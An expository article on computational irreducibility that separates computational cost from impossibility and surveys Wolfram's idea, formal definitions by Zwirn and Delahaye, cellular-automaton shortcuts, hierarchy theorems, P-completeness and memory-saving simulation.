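# Computational cost and computational impossibility: when a long calculation counts as irreducible

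## Four different claims behind "it cannot be predicted"

Computational complexity theory studies how much work a calculation takes. Computability theory, an older branch of computer science, studies which questions a calculation can answer at all. In the 1980s the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, which applies to processes whose outcome nobody could find in substantially fewer steps than the processes themselves take. People draw on all three when they argue that a system such as the weather, a living cell or an AI cannot be predicted.

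Many such arguments infer from a long calculation that no shorter one would have worked. Suppose a research group runs a simulation for a week on a large machine and gets its answer. From the run alone, the group knows that a week of computing is enough, but not that it is necessary. A better method might have produced the same answer in a few hours.

A better method in this sense is a shortcut that gets the same answer in substantially fewer steps than running the process itself. People can use "it cannot be predicted" to make at least four different claims about shortcuts.

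- No procedure exists. An office worker looks at a frozen screen and wonders whether the program will finish or hang forever. No single method can settle that correctly for every program and every input, however long the method runs (computer scientists call this the halting problem).
- A procedure exists, and no shortcut is possible. To total a till receipt, someone has to look at every price, because any price they skipped could change the sum. A receipt with 200 items takes 200 looks.
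- A procedure exists, and nobody knows a shortcut. The philosopher of science Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, mentions the seating plan for a wedding, where friends should share a table and enemies should not. Nobody has found a method that always gets an exact solution and stays affordable as the guest list grows. Nobody has proven that there is no such method, either.
- The cost is too high for this predictor, meaning the person or program that wants the outcome early, with its own knowledge, computing power and deadline. A shopkeeper with pencil and paper cannot add up a year of receipts before the accountant arrives at noon. A laptop can.

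These claims need different evidence. The claim that no procedure or no shortcut exists needs a mathematical proof. The claim that nobody knows a shortcut describes what people have found so far, and one good idea can make it false. Whether a calculation takes too much work depends on who needs the answer and by when. A calculation can also have no shortcut and still take little work, as with the till receipt, where the minimum is 200 looks.

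### Counting steps

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to carry out. Its computational cost is the number of steps it takes, where a step is any basic operation the analyst chooses to count as one, such as adding two numbers. Counting steps instead of seconds measures the method independently of the machine's speed. The number of steps usually grows with the size of the input, such as the length of a receipt being added up, and this growth is called the algorithm's time complexity.

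Tabatabaei Ghomi gives a small example of a calculation that can be shortened twice without changing the answer. One bacterium divides into two, each of those divides into two, and so on, and none die. The task is to find how many there are after n generations.

The most literal algorithm goes through the bacteria one at a time and adds 1 to the total for each division. That takes 1 addition in the first generation, 2 in the next, then 4, then 8, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 additions over n generations. Because the population doubles each generation, an algorithm can instead double the running total once per generation, which takes only n steps.

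Repeated squaring is faster still, because the answer is 2ⁿ and computing a power doesn't require going through every generation. For n = 30, it starts from 2 and produces 2², 2³, 2⁶, 2⁷, 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2³⁰, each time either squaring the latest number or multiplying it by 2. This takes seven multiplications and never computes the number of bacteria in generation 20.

| Method | Growth | Steps for n = 30 | Steps for n = 60 |
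|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 for each dividing bacterium | O(2ⁿ) | 1,073,741,823 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |
| Double once per generation | O(n) | 30 | 60 |
| Repeated squaring | O(log n) | 7 | 8 |

The "Growth" column uses O-notation, the standard shorthand for how the amount of computation grows with n. It keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops constant factors. The logarithm log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. Going from 30 generations to 60 therefore adds only one multiplication to the bottom row, compared with about a billion billion additions to the top row.

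Because O-notation drops constants, it ranks methods for large inputs, and the ranking may be reversed for small ones. Tabatabaei Ghomi also describes a padded version of the doubling method, which does extra operations in every generation but is still O(n). The literal one-by-one count is faster than this version until about the tenth generation.

### What a slow program proves

Any algorithm that solves a problem gives an upper bound on the amount of computation the problem requires. A lower bound is an amount that every possible method needs, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Because a proof of a lower bound must cover all of these methods, it must first fix a model of computation, which is a list of the allowed steps.

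The bacteria example shows how far an upper bound can be from the minimum number of steps. Someone who knew only the literal algorithm would have a correct upper bound of more than a billion steps for n = 30. Thirty and seven are also correct upper bounds, but even seven is not the minimum. The sequence 2², 2³, 2⁵, 2¹⁰, 2¹⁵, 2³⁰ takes six multiplications, if we can multiply any two numbers already written down.

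A multiplication can at most double the largest exponent reached so far, so four multiplications starting from 2 get no further than 2¹⁶. Every method that only multiplies therefore needs at least five to reach 2³⁰. (Checking the possible sequences of five rules that out too, so the true minimum is six.) This argument establishes a lower bound, which watching the slow algorithm run could not have done. The bound holds only when the allowed step is a multiplication. If the allowed step is writing one decimal digit, writing down the answer, 1,073,741,824, takes ten steps by itself.

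So a slow program establishes only an upper bound. In his January 2026 essay *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram ran all 4,096 Turing machines of one very small size. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules.) Of these machines, 299 do the same trivial job of returning the number they started with. Some stop after a single step. For others, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of digits, and the slowest take 509 steps to turn 127 into 127, so someone who had seen only a slow machine might well have thought the job was hard.

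Wolfram also obtained lower bounds, because he could try every machine in the set. He found eight functions that no machine of that size computes in less than quadratic time, meaning time that grows with the square of the input's length. These bounds hold only for that set of machines. Among machines one size larger, he found ten that compute one of the eight functions slightly faster, though still in quadratic time.

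For ordinary programs, nobody can try all the alternatives. As Wolfram admitted in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), people doing a computation normally cannot tell whether their method is the most efficient, and new algorithms have several times made calculations far more efficient than anyone had thought possible.

Large numbers deserve the same caution. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that finding the shortest round trip through 100 towns would take 10⁶² centuries, even for a being that could use every atom in the universe as a processor. That is the time needed to try every route. It is an upper bound, and nobody has proven that every method must take anywhere near as long.

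### Wolfram's definition

Wolfram's term "computational irreducibility" refers to the claim that a process's outcome can be found by running or watching the process, but not by any shortcut.

Wolfram (1985) set out the idea in a short physics paper, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. He observed that much of theoretical physics consists of finding calculations that reproduce an outcome without tracing each step. His later example is the formula for a single idealised planet orbiting a star, which gives the planet's position on any date without following the orbit up to that date. But he argued that a computer is also a physical system and can determine its own future only by going through it. "No shortcut is possible", he wrote, and he suggested that the same is true of many other physical systems, whose own evolution is "effectively the most efficient procedure for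 determining their future".

People usually quote the version in Wolfram's 2002 book. He writes that there is in effect no way to predict the behaviour of a computationally irreducible system without going through "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". "Almost" allows small savings, and a formal definition needs a precise limit on their size.

He carefully distinguished irreducibility from chaos. A chaotic system is hard to predict because the predictor lacks exact information, and a tiny error about the starting conditions can ruin the forecast. With an irreducible system, even a predictor who knew the rules and the starting conditions perfectly would still have to do the calculation.

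A faster computer can cut the waiting time, but it does not count as a shortcut, as *Computational Irreducibility*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld, points out. A machine twice as fast finishes the billion bacterial additions in half the time, but it still performs every one of them.

Wolfram makes a similar point in his own book. One can always write a new rule that does several of the old steps at once, but the new rule is more complicated and may save no real effort. Real shortcuts tend to save much more. His examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, with each cell's new colour depending only on the cells near it. For some that produce repetitive or nested patterns, he could find the colour of a cell after a million steps with a calculation of just 20 steps. The work grows with the number of binary digits in the step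 count, and 1,000,000 has 20. For an irreducible automaton, one would have to follow all million steps, which Wolfram pointed out is exponentially more work when the input is measured by its number of digits.

Wolfram mostly did not know that any particular automaton was irreducible, and his wording shows it. The book sets three automata side by side. Two are plainly repetitive, so one can read off their future. He writes that the third "appears to be computationally irreducible", because a significant shortcut begins to seem quite implausible when one looks at the pictures. This is reasonable evidence that nobody knows a shortcut, since he had looked at a great many of these patterns, but it does not establish a lower bound. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he posed the matter as an open problem for rule 30, a simple automaton with a random-looking centre column, asking whether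 finding the nth cell of that column requires at least on the order of n steps.

Wolfram expected irreducibility nearly everywhere because of what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple carry out computations of equal sophistication. To outrun a system, a predictor would have to perform more sophisticated computations than the system does. If the principle is right, no predictor can, so Wolfram infers that practically everything beyond repetitive and nested behaviour is irreducible.

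The principle is a conjecture, which Wolfram calls "a bold hypothesis" in *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*, the chapter that sets it out. Part of the conjecture is that nearly every automaton with complicated behaviour can act as a general-purpose computer. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that researchers have demonstrated this for only a very limited number. Wolfram also found one class of systems that look complicated but are reducible, though he strongly suspects that such systems are very rare.

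## What a definition of "no shortcut" has to say

Wolfram wrote that predicting an irreducible process takes "almost as many steps" as the process itself, a phrase too loose to prove anything about. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, tried to replace it with a formal definition.

They worked mainly with elementary cellular automata, the simplest kind, which have one row of cells, two colours and rules that use only a cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. A pattern that starts from a single black cell can spread by one cell on each side at every step, so row n is up to 2n + 1 cells wide. Computing every row up to row n takes about n² cell updates, or roughly a trillion for n = 1,000,000. Someone who wants only the last row would like to avoid most of those updates.

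A definition of "no shortcut" has to say how far a method may differ from computing the automaton's rows one by one. Wolfram's idea can naturally be read as saying that no method can reach row n without producing every earlier row, but this is too strict if taken literally. Suppose a program stores each row with its colours swapped and swaps them back only in the last one. It never produces the automaton's own earlier rows, yet nobody would call it a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye describe the general case, in which one program goes through slightly altered versions of all the states and a second program corrects the final one. A definition has to treat this as following the same sequence of states.

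### A single answer is never irreducible

Some program simply prints row 1,000,000 of rule 30, whatever that row looks like. That program needs about two million steps, one for each cell, instead of a trillion. Nobody could write it without already knowing the row, but a claim that no shorter calculation exists also covers programs that nobody knows how to write. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any fixed piece of data is always something like "print this".

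However, any table of stored answers is finite, so one that holds the first million rows does not contain the next. Therefore, only a rule that produces infinitely many answers can be irreducible, and a shortcut must be one fixed program that takes n as input and computes the nth state correctly for every n.

*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) argues that ordinary time complexity, which describes how running time grows with input size, doesn't capture Wolfram's idea of a system running from one fixed start. But the two approaches are compatible if the step number, n, counts as the input. For example, Rule 30 can always start from one black cell, and computing step n is still a different problem for each n. The final output of one particular run, such as a single week-long simulation, can't sensibly be called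 irreducible.

### Definitions that failed

Zwirn and Delahaye began with definitions based on the complexity of the states themselves. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand repetitions of "01" have low complexity, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. They first defined an automaton as irreducible if describing row n always took a longer program than describing the number n.

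This test gives the wrong answer for an automaton that adds one black cell at each end at every step. Row n is 2n + 1 black cells, and its shortest description is roughly the number n plus a fixed instruction to print 2n + 1 black cells. That is slightly longer than n alone, so the automaton passes the test even though its rows are easy to predict.

A different cut-off would not have helped, because a short program can run for a very long time. "Run rule 30 for n steps" describes row n completely, and the only part of that description that gets longer is the number n.

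The same mistake appears in more recent work. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, calls a process P irreducible if, for almost all inputs i,

K(P(i) | i) ≥ (steps P takes on i) − c.

Here c is a constant, and K(P(i) | i) is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. But P is such a program, so K is never much larger than the length of P, however long P runs. A process can therefore satisfy the inequality only if its running time stays below some fixed limit on almost all inputs. Rule 30 fails it after a few steps, and so does every other process anyone would want to call irreducible.

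The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which uses time instead of length. The depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to print it. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just copies it out. A long row of zeros is also shallow for its length. A deep string has regularities, but producing them from a short description takes a long computation.

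Zwirn and Delahaye considered requiring each row to be deeper than the one before. Because a single row might happen to be simple, they then considered requiring only that depth grow on the order of n² overall. Any process with yes-or-no answers is a counterexample. In the centre column of rule 30, for instance, the nth cell is either black or white. Nobody knows a quick way to find its colour, yet a program that prints a single 0 or 1 finishes at once, so the answers never become deep. Irreducibility concerns one program that has to produce all the answers, but depth allows a different shortest program for each.

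They then tried a definition based only on speed, in which an automaton is irreducible if no program that computes all its rows can reach row n in fewer than the order of n² steps. This time they objected that the definition doesn't account for the path, since a program might take as long as the simulation without going through anything like the earlier states. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, illustrates the difference with factorials. One can compute 5! as 5 × 4 = 20, 20 × 3 = 60 and 60 × 2 = 120. Working upwards from 2 also takes three multiplications, but it goes through 3! = 6 and 4! = 24, which the downward calculation never produces.

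How serious this objection is depends on what the definition is for. The speed definition is good enough for a predictor who only wants the answer early. But the path matters for Wolfram's stronger claim that one has to follow what the system does.

### Every method must pass close to every state

The final definition starts from plain simulation and then specifies what counts as close to it. Zwirn's 2013 revision reads as follows.

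1. An enumerating machine takes the number n and writes out state 1, state 2 and so on up to state n.
2. The benchmark is the fastest enumerating machine, ignoring constant factors. Without the word "fastest", anyone could create a shortcut by first slowing the process down. *A Dissection of NKS* (2013), a set of notes on Wolfram's book, mentions a slowed-down rule 30, which would look just as random and which the ordinary rule 30 would easily outrun.
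3. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes out other results, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, in order. One fixed conversion program must be able to turn each of them into the corresponding state quickly. "Quickly" means in O(T/n) steps, where T is the time that the fastest possible program takes to reach state n, so the limit is about the average time per state.
4. A process is irreducible if every program that computes all its states works by way of such an approximation.

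The program with the photographic negatives now counts as following the path, because each rᵢ is the negative of row i and converting it to row i takes one colour swap per cell.

Zwirn's main correction was to the time limit in step 3. The 2011 paper had required the conversion to take a vanishing fraction of the average time per state. If simulating n rows of an automaton takes n² steps, the average is about n steps per row. But a row has up to 2n + 1 cells, and writing them down takes at least that many steps. No conversion program could have met the old limit, so no automaton whose rows keep growing could have qualified as irreducible.

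It follows from this definition that no program can compute the states of an irreducible process faster than the fastest enumerating machine, except by a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes these states passes through r₁ to rₙ. Running the conversion program on each result as it appears turns the original program into an enumerating machine. The n conversions take about n times the average time per state, which is of the same order as the whole computation, so they slow the original program by only a constant factor. Since the resulting machine is no faster than the fastest enumerating machine, the original program can be faster by at most that factor.

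Zwirn also calls a process strongly irreducible if every n requires the full path, and irreducible if infinitely many do. Inserting a 1 after every state of a strongly irreducible process makes half of the answers trivial and leaves the other half as hard as before, so the new process is irreducible but not strongly irreducible. Zwirn assumes that a fastest program exists. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have none, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. Zwirn excludes these problems, which he describes as artificial.

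Nobody has proved that any process meets the definition, so rule 30 and rule 110 are still candidates. Zwirn (2023) writes in *Explaining Emergence* that it is an open problem whether computationally irreducible functions exist at all. Complexity theorists can prove that some functions require a large amount of computation, but this does not show that every method must go through the same steps.

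The first candidate on the 2011 list, 2ⁿ written in base 10, was a poor choice. Zwirn later pointed out that computing 3ⁿ requires only some of the earlier powers, because 3²ⁿ = 3ⁿ × 3ⁿ. This is the repeated squaring that shortened the bacteria count, and it also works for 2ⁿ. An enumerating machine that lists every power up to 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ has to write about 150 billion digits. Repeated squaring reaches the last power, which has 301,030 digits, in 25 multiplications. With fast methods for multiplying long numbers, these multiplications take far less work than writing the list.

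### A shortcut for rule 90

Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. Starting from a single black cell, it produces a pattern of nested triangles. For patterns like this, Wolfram claimed he could find the colour of a cell a million steps ahead in about 20 steps, and for rule 90 the method can be written in a few lines.

If black is 1 and white is 0, each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2, meaning the remainder after dividing by 2. Every cell thus passes its value on to the left and to the right. The colour of a cell at time t and position x depends on how many routes lead there from the starting cell, if a route moves one place left or right at every step. An odd number of routes makes the cell black. A route that ends at x after t steps must have gone right (t + x)/2 times, and the number of ways to choose those steps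 is a binomial coefficient. So, when t + x is even and x lies between −t and t,

cell(t, x) = C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2.

When t + x is odd, no route reaches the cell, so it is white. For t = 6 and x = 2, the formula gives C(6, 4) = 15, which is odd, so the cell should be black. Applying the rule by hand gives these rows.

| Time | Positions of the black cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −2, 2 |
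| 3 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| 4 | −4, 4 |
| 5 | −5, −3, 3, 5 |
| 6 | −6, −2, 2, 6 |

At time 5, position 1 is white and position 3 is black. Exactly one neighbour of position 2 is black, so position 2 turns black at time 6, which matches the formula.

For t = 1,000,000, the binomial coefficient itself can have about 300,000 digits, but we only need to know whether it is odd. The numbers C(6, k) are the coefficients of (1 + z)⁶. Modulo 2, (1 + z)² equals 1 + z², because the middle term 2z is even, and for the same reason (1 + z)⁴ equals 1 + z⁴. Since 6 = 4 + 2,

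(1 + z)⁶ = (1 + z⁴)(1 + z²) = 1 + z² + z⁴ + z⁶ (mod 2).

The odd coefficients are at k = 0, 2, 4 and 6. In general, C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. In binary, t = 6 is 110. The cell at x = 2 has k = 4, or 100, so it is black. The cell at x = 0 has k = 3, or 011, whose last 1 is in a place where 6 has a 0, so it is white.

Finding one cell in row 1,000,000 this way takes about 20 comparisons of digits. The method also shows that the row has only 128 black cells among its 2,000,001 positions, since 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary and 2⁷ = 128. Writing out the whole row still takes at least one step per cell. The saving therefore depends on what is being predicted. Finding one cell in row n takes about log n steps and writing out the full row takes about n, while simulation takes about n² in either case.

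### A saving that works for every rule

*Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2025) also writes rule 30 as a sum modulo 2. If a, b and c are the left, middle and right cells, the new cell is a + b + c + bc. Because of the product bc, the effects of separate cells no longer simply add up, so the shortcut of counting routes doesn't work for rule 30, although there might be another.

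Natal and Al-saadi found a small saving that works for every one-dimensional automaton. One step of an elementary rule turns three cells into one. Two steps turn five cells into one, and there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to colour five cells, so a program can work out all the results in advance and store them in a table. For rule 30, for instance, the five cells white-white-black-white-white lead to a white cell two steps later. The program can then go from row 2 directly to row 4, then to row 6, and so on.

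A lookup table that advances k steps at once covers 2k + 1 cells and has 2²ᵏ⁺¹ entries. It cuts the number of cells to compute from about n² to n²/k. But each extra step makes the table four times larger, and filling in one entry takes k² cell updates. The following figures are for row 1,000,000, counting one cell update or one table lookup as one step.

| Rows per jump (k) | Table entries | Steps to build the table | Lookups to reach the row | Total |
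|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain simulation) | 8 | none | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion |
| 10 | 2.1 million | 0.2 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 12 | 34 million | 4.8 billion | 83 billion | 88 billion |
| 14 | 537 million | 105 billion | 71 billion | 177 billion |
| 16 | 8.6 billion | 2,199 billion | 63 billion | 2,262 billion |

With k = 12, the best choice here, the calculation takes about an eleventh as many steps as plain simulation. Natal and Al-saadi find the best k by setting the time needed to build the table equal to the time needed to use it. Their equation, which leaves out constant factors, gives about 14 for this row and only about 32 for a row a million times further on. The best k grows like log n, so the total time is O(n²/log n).

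They put the memory this saving requires at O(n²/(log n)³). A smaller table gives most of the benefit with much less memory. With k = 10, the table has about as many entries as the row has cells, and the saving in computation is still tenfold.

On real computers, an older technique works better. *Cellular Automata*, a review of simulation techniques, describes packing 32 or 64 cells into one computer word so that the machine can process them all at once. This speeds up the calculation only by a constant factor, but a large one. Natal and Al-saadi found that packed code was several times faster than theirs for any reasonable number of rows. They estimated that a table for 27 steps at once would overtake the packed code after about 60 years and would fill 4.5 petabytes of memory.

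### How large a saving should count

Zwirn's definition ignores constant factors, so "almost as many steps" cannot mean 90% or even 10% of the steps. This is necessary because of the linear speed-up theorem, a standard result about Turing machines. It shows that a more elaborate machine can cut the running time of any long computation to a tenth or a hundredth, apart from the time needed to read the input. If these savings counted, nothing would be irreducible.

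The factor log n is harder to dismiss because it grows without limit, but it depends on what counts as a step. Natal and Al-saadi use the random-access machine, an idealised computer that can fetch any entry of a table in one step. With k = 12, the address of an entry is 25 binary digits long. If the machine needed one step for each digit, every lookup would take 25 steps and skip only 12 rows, so the table would no longer save any steps.

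Other assumptions make the saving larger. *Which arithmetic operations can be performed in constant time in the RAM* (2022) uses tables that advance a block of cells by several steps in one lookup. Applied to rule 30, with blocks of about log n cells, this method would reduce the work to about n²/(log n)² lookups. Zwirn's definition uses Turing machines with several tapes, which cannot look up a table entry in one step, so these results do not show whether rule 30 meets the definition.

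The number of steps a calculation takes can depend heavily on the machine that runs it. Zwirn and Delahaye note that checking whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards takes on the order of n² steps on a Turing machine with one tape, but only on the order of n steps with two. A comparison between a process and a proposed shortcut is therefore fair only if both run on the same kind of machine.

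Some authors use "no shortcut" to mean a different limit. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) claims that finding a cell in row N of rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". This is literally false, because a composed rule can skip a dozen rows at a time for rule 110 too. But the paper is about parallel computing, and it claims that using many processors at once would not make the calculation dramatically quicker. That limit applies to waiting time, so a method can reduce the total work without breaking it. Wolfram's prize question about rule 30 involves yet another limit, the order of n steps for the nth cell of the centre column. The composed rule does not answer that question, because n²/log n is still far more than n.

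A saving by a factor of log n should probably not count as a shortcut. It is available for every one-dimensional automaton, so counting it would make all of them reducible, and the definition would no longer distinguish rule 30 from rule 90. A better threshold would be a saving that grows as a power of n, such as going from n² steps to n¹·⁵, which for row 1,000,000 means a billion steps instead of a trillion. Rule 90 easily meets this threshold, but no known method meets it for rule 30.

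The drawback of this choice is that a process can count as irreducible even when a faster method would save enough time to matter to someone with a deadline. If a simulation takes a week, a method that needs an eleventh of the steps finishes in about 15 hours.

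## What has been proven about unavoidable cost

Nobody has proven that rule 30 lacks a shortcut, but some other questions are known to take a lot of computing whatever the program. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers with more time can answer more yes/no questions. Zwirn and Delahaye give an example for Turing machines with two tapes, where n is the length of the input. Some questions take on the order of n²(log n)² steps, and no program can reduce that to the order of n².

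### A question with a proven minimum cost

The proof uses a question about programs. An interpreter is a program that takes the text of another program and runs it. A fixed interpreter runs a program on the program's own text, which has length n. The question is whether the program answers "no" before the interpreter has taken n³ steps.

Anyone can find the answer in about n³ steps by running the interpreter with a timer. The following argument shows that n² steps are not enough.

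1. Suppose that a program Q answers the question correctly for every text in at most n² steps.
2. The interpreter runs Q more slowly than Q runs by itself, by a factor of log n times some constant. For long texts this factor is smaller than n, so the interpreter gets through Q's whole run within n³ steps. If Q's own text is too short for this, one can lengthen it with comments that do nothing.
3. Now give Q its own lengthened text. If Q answers "no", it has answered "no" within the limit, so the correct answer was "yes". If Q answers "yes", it has not answered "no", so the correct answer was "no".
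4. Q is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, the diagonal holds the answer each program gives when run on its own text. The question reverses those answers. The argument holds however Q works, so it establishes a lower bound.

This is a bound on the worst case. The comments can have any length, so every program that keeps to n² steps fails on infinitely many texts, but it may be right about most of the others. For example, if the text is a program whose only instruction is to print "yes", it clearly never answers "no".

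### No fast way to predict programs in general

Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from its description. A good universal machine is slower than the machines it runs by only a logarithmic factor. A far faster one would speed up every slow program run on it, including programs for problems that the theorem has shown cannot be solved quickly. Zwirn and Delahaye put the largest possible saving at a factor of about (log n)² for an input of n symbols, which is roughly 400 when n is a million.

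The hierarchy theorem also implies that no polynomial-time method can decide whether a given program halts on a given input within t steps, where t is a number written out in digits. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Running the program answers the question but can take up to t steps, and a limit of 10³⁰ steps has only 31 digits.

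To see why, take a question that some program answers in about 4ⁿ steps and that no program answers in 2ⁿ steps, let alone in polynomial time. Such questions exist by the hierarchy theorem. Change the program so that it halts if the answer is "yes" and runs forever if the answer is "no", then ask whether it halts within slightly more than 4ⁿ steps. This limit has only about 2n binary digits, so the new question is not much longer than the old one. A polynomial-time method for the new question would therefore also answer the old one in polynomial time, which is impossible.

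The result depends on how one writes the limit. With t tally marks instead of digits, the input itself has length t or more, and simply running the program takes polynomial time. (With no limit at all, the question becomes the halting problem, which no method settles at any cost.)

A prediction method that has to work for every program can therefore do little better than running the program. A particular program may be much easier to predict, as with the bacteria count, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to tell whether it is.

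Some cellular automata are hard to predict for the same reason. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) notes that an automaton can easily be built to carry out a Turing machine's computation in real time. If that machine is universal, no polynomial-time method can predict the automaton t rows ahead from every possible starting row, again with t written in digits. But the proof requires choosing the starting row, because that row contains the program. Wolfram made the same point about rule 30. A proof that rule 30 is universal would show only that, for any given program, some starting row makes it run that program. The pattern from the single black cell might still be predictable.

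### Functions with no fastest program

The problems that Zwirn excluded from his definition have no fastest program, so they have no definite minimum running time. They come from Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967. For any program that computes one of Blum's functions, another program is faster on all but finitely many inputs, taking, for example, only the logarithm of the first program's running time. That program can be improved on in the same way, and so can every program after it. Wolfram calls such computations "arbitrarily computationally reducible" in his short note *Speed-up theorems*.

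Blum's construction also works by making the new function differ from the output of programs that are too fast. It numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and allows program i h(x − i) steps on input x, where h is a very rapidly growing function. If a program finishes within its allowance on some input, the new function takes a different value there, so that program doesn't compute it. So if program 10 computes the function, it must take more than h(x − 10) steps on all but finitely many inputs.

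To compute the function, a program runs the numbered programs to see which of them to contradict. Each needs to be contradicted only once, so the program can store a table of what happens to the first 20, say, and check only the later ones, which have smaller step allowances. It then takes roughly h(x − 20) steps, and a longer table makes it faster still. If h(x + 1) is 2 to the power h(x), each additional entry cuts the number of steps to roughly its logarithm.

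No general method can work out these tables, because no method can always tell whether a program that has not been contradicted so far ever will be. None of the programs is fast in the ordinary sense, since h(x − 20) is still enormous. Blum's functions therefore do not undermine the idea of a lower bound. He built them to have no fastest program, and nobody has shown that an everyday problem behaves the same way.

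### Adding processors

A process that needs many steps can still finish early if many processors can share the work. The class P contains the yes/no problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve together in a time that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the size of the input. Adding up a long receipt is easy to share in this way. Each processor adds one pair of prices, then half as many processors add pairs of subtotals, and so on, so 1,024 prices take ten rounds.

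Most researchers believe that some problems in P cannot be shared out like this, which would make NC and P different classes, but nobody has proven it. The best candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it using very little memory. If even one P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* therefore calls them "the most likely to be inherently sequential".

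A standard example of a P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a circuit of logic gates from its wiring and inputs. Researchers often show that predicting a physical model is P-complete by choosing starting conditions that act as wires and gates, so that predicting the model also gives the circuit's output.

Others had already shown that rule 110 could run any program, but the known method was exponentially slow. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, Neary and Woods (2006) showed that rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine in polynomial time, so predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete.

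The speed of the imitation is essential. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* infers that rule 110 has no shortcuts from its ability to run any program, but that ability alone does not prove the point. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) describes automata that can carry out any computation but, under a standard unproven assumption, cannot do so efficiently.

P-completeness also doesn't imply that the naive algorithm is optimal, even if NC and P are different. Some authors make that inference. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017), which proves P-completeness for a family of simple machines that move around a grid, says that researchers regard such a system as unpredictable because the naive algorithm is optimal. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* contains what amounts to a counterexample to that inference, although its subject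 is a different measure of difficulty. It constructs P-complete automata that simulate a Turing machine very slowly, taking, for instance, n³ steps to simulate n steps of the machine. At that rate, the automaton needs a billion steps to simulate a thousand. Anyone who recognises the machine in the starting row can run it directly and skip nearly all of the automaton's steps.

Sometimes the possible speedup can be bounded more precisely. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies lattice gases, in which particles hop and collide on a grid as a crude model of a fluid. Under a stronger unproven assumption, it concludes that many processors could not predict t steps in a time that grows more slowly than the square root of t. This does not rule out predicting a million steps in about a thousand rounds.

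### Saving memory instead of time

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that a computation of t steps on a Turing machine with any fixed number of tapes can be redone with about √(t log t) cells of memory. The best earlier bound, from the 1970s, was about t/log t cells. If we ignore constant factors, the bound for a trillion steps falls from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million.

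His method recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. It divides the run into blocks of b steps. A tape head moves at most one cell per step, so within a block the machine can read and change only a short stretch of each tape. Recomputing the last block requires the results of the block before it and of the earlier blocks that last changed those stretches. Those blocks depend on earlier ones in turn, so the dependencies form a tree up to t/b levels deep.

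The obvious way to work through this tree keeps b cells in use on every level, or about t cells in total, so it saves no memory. But in 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to evaluate such trees that reuses the same working memory on every level. It needs only about b cells, plus (t/b) log b more to track its position. Williams balanced the two amounts by setting b to about √(t log t).

Williams's simulation saves memory but takes more time. With blocks of b steps, a single evaluation at one point of the tree takes time exponential in b. For a run of a trillion steps, the number of steps this takes has around two million digits. A computation can therefore have a shortcut in memory even if it has none in time. Williams's result does not yet cover computers that can jump to any memory address, unless the addresses are easy to work out in advance.

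The theorem also doesn't reduce the memory needed for rule 30. Computing n rows takes about n² updates, but only the latest row has to be kept in memory, so plain simulation already uses memory on the order of √t for t updates.

Williams pointed out that a slightly better way to evaluate trees, one that needed only logarithmic memory, would remove the factor of log t under the square root. The method in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) is much faster than Cook and Mertz's but still needs slightly more than logarithmic memory.

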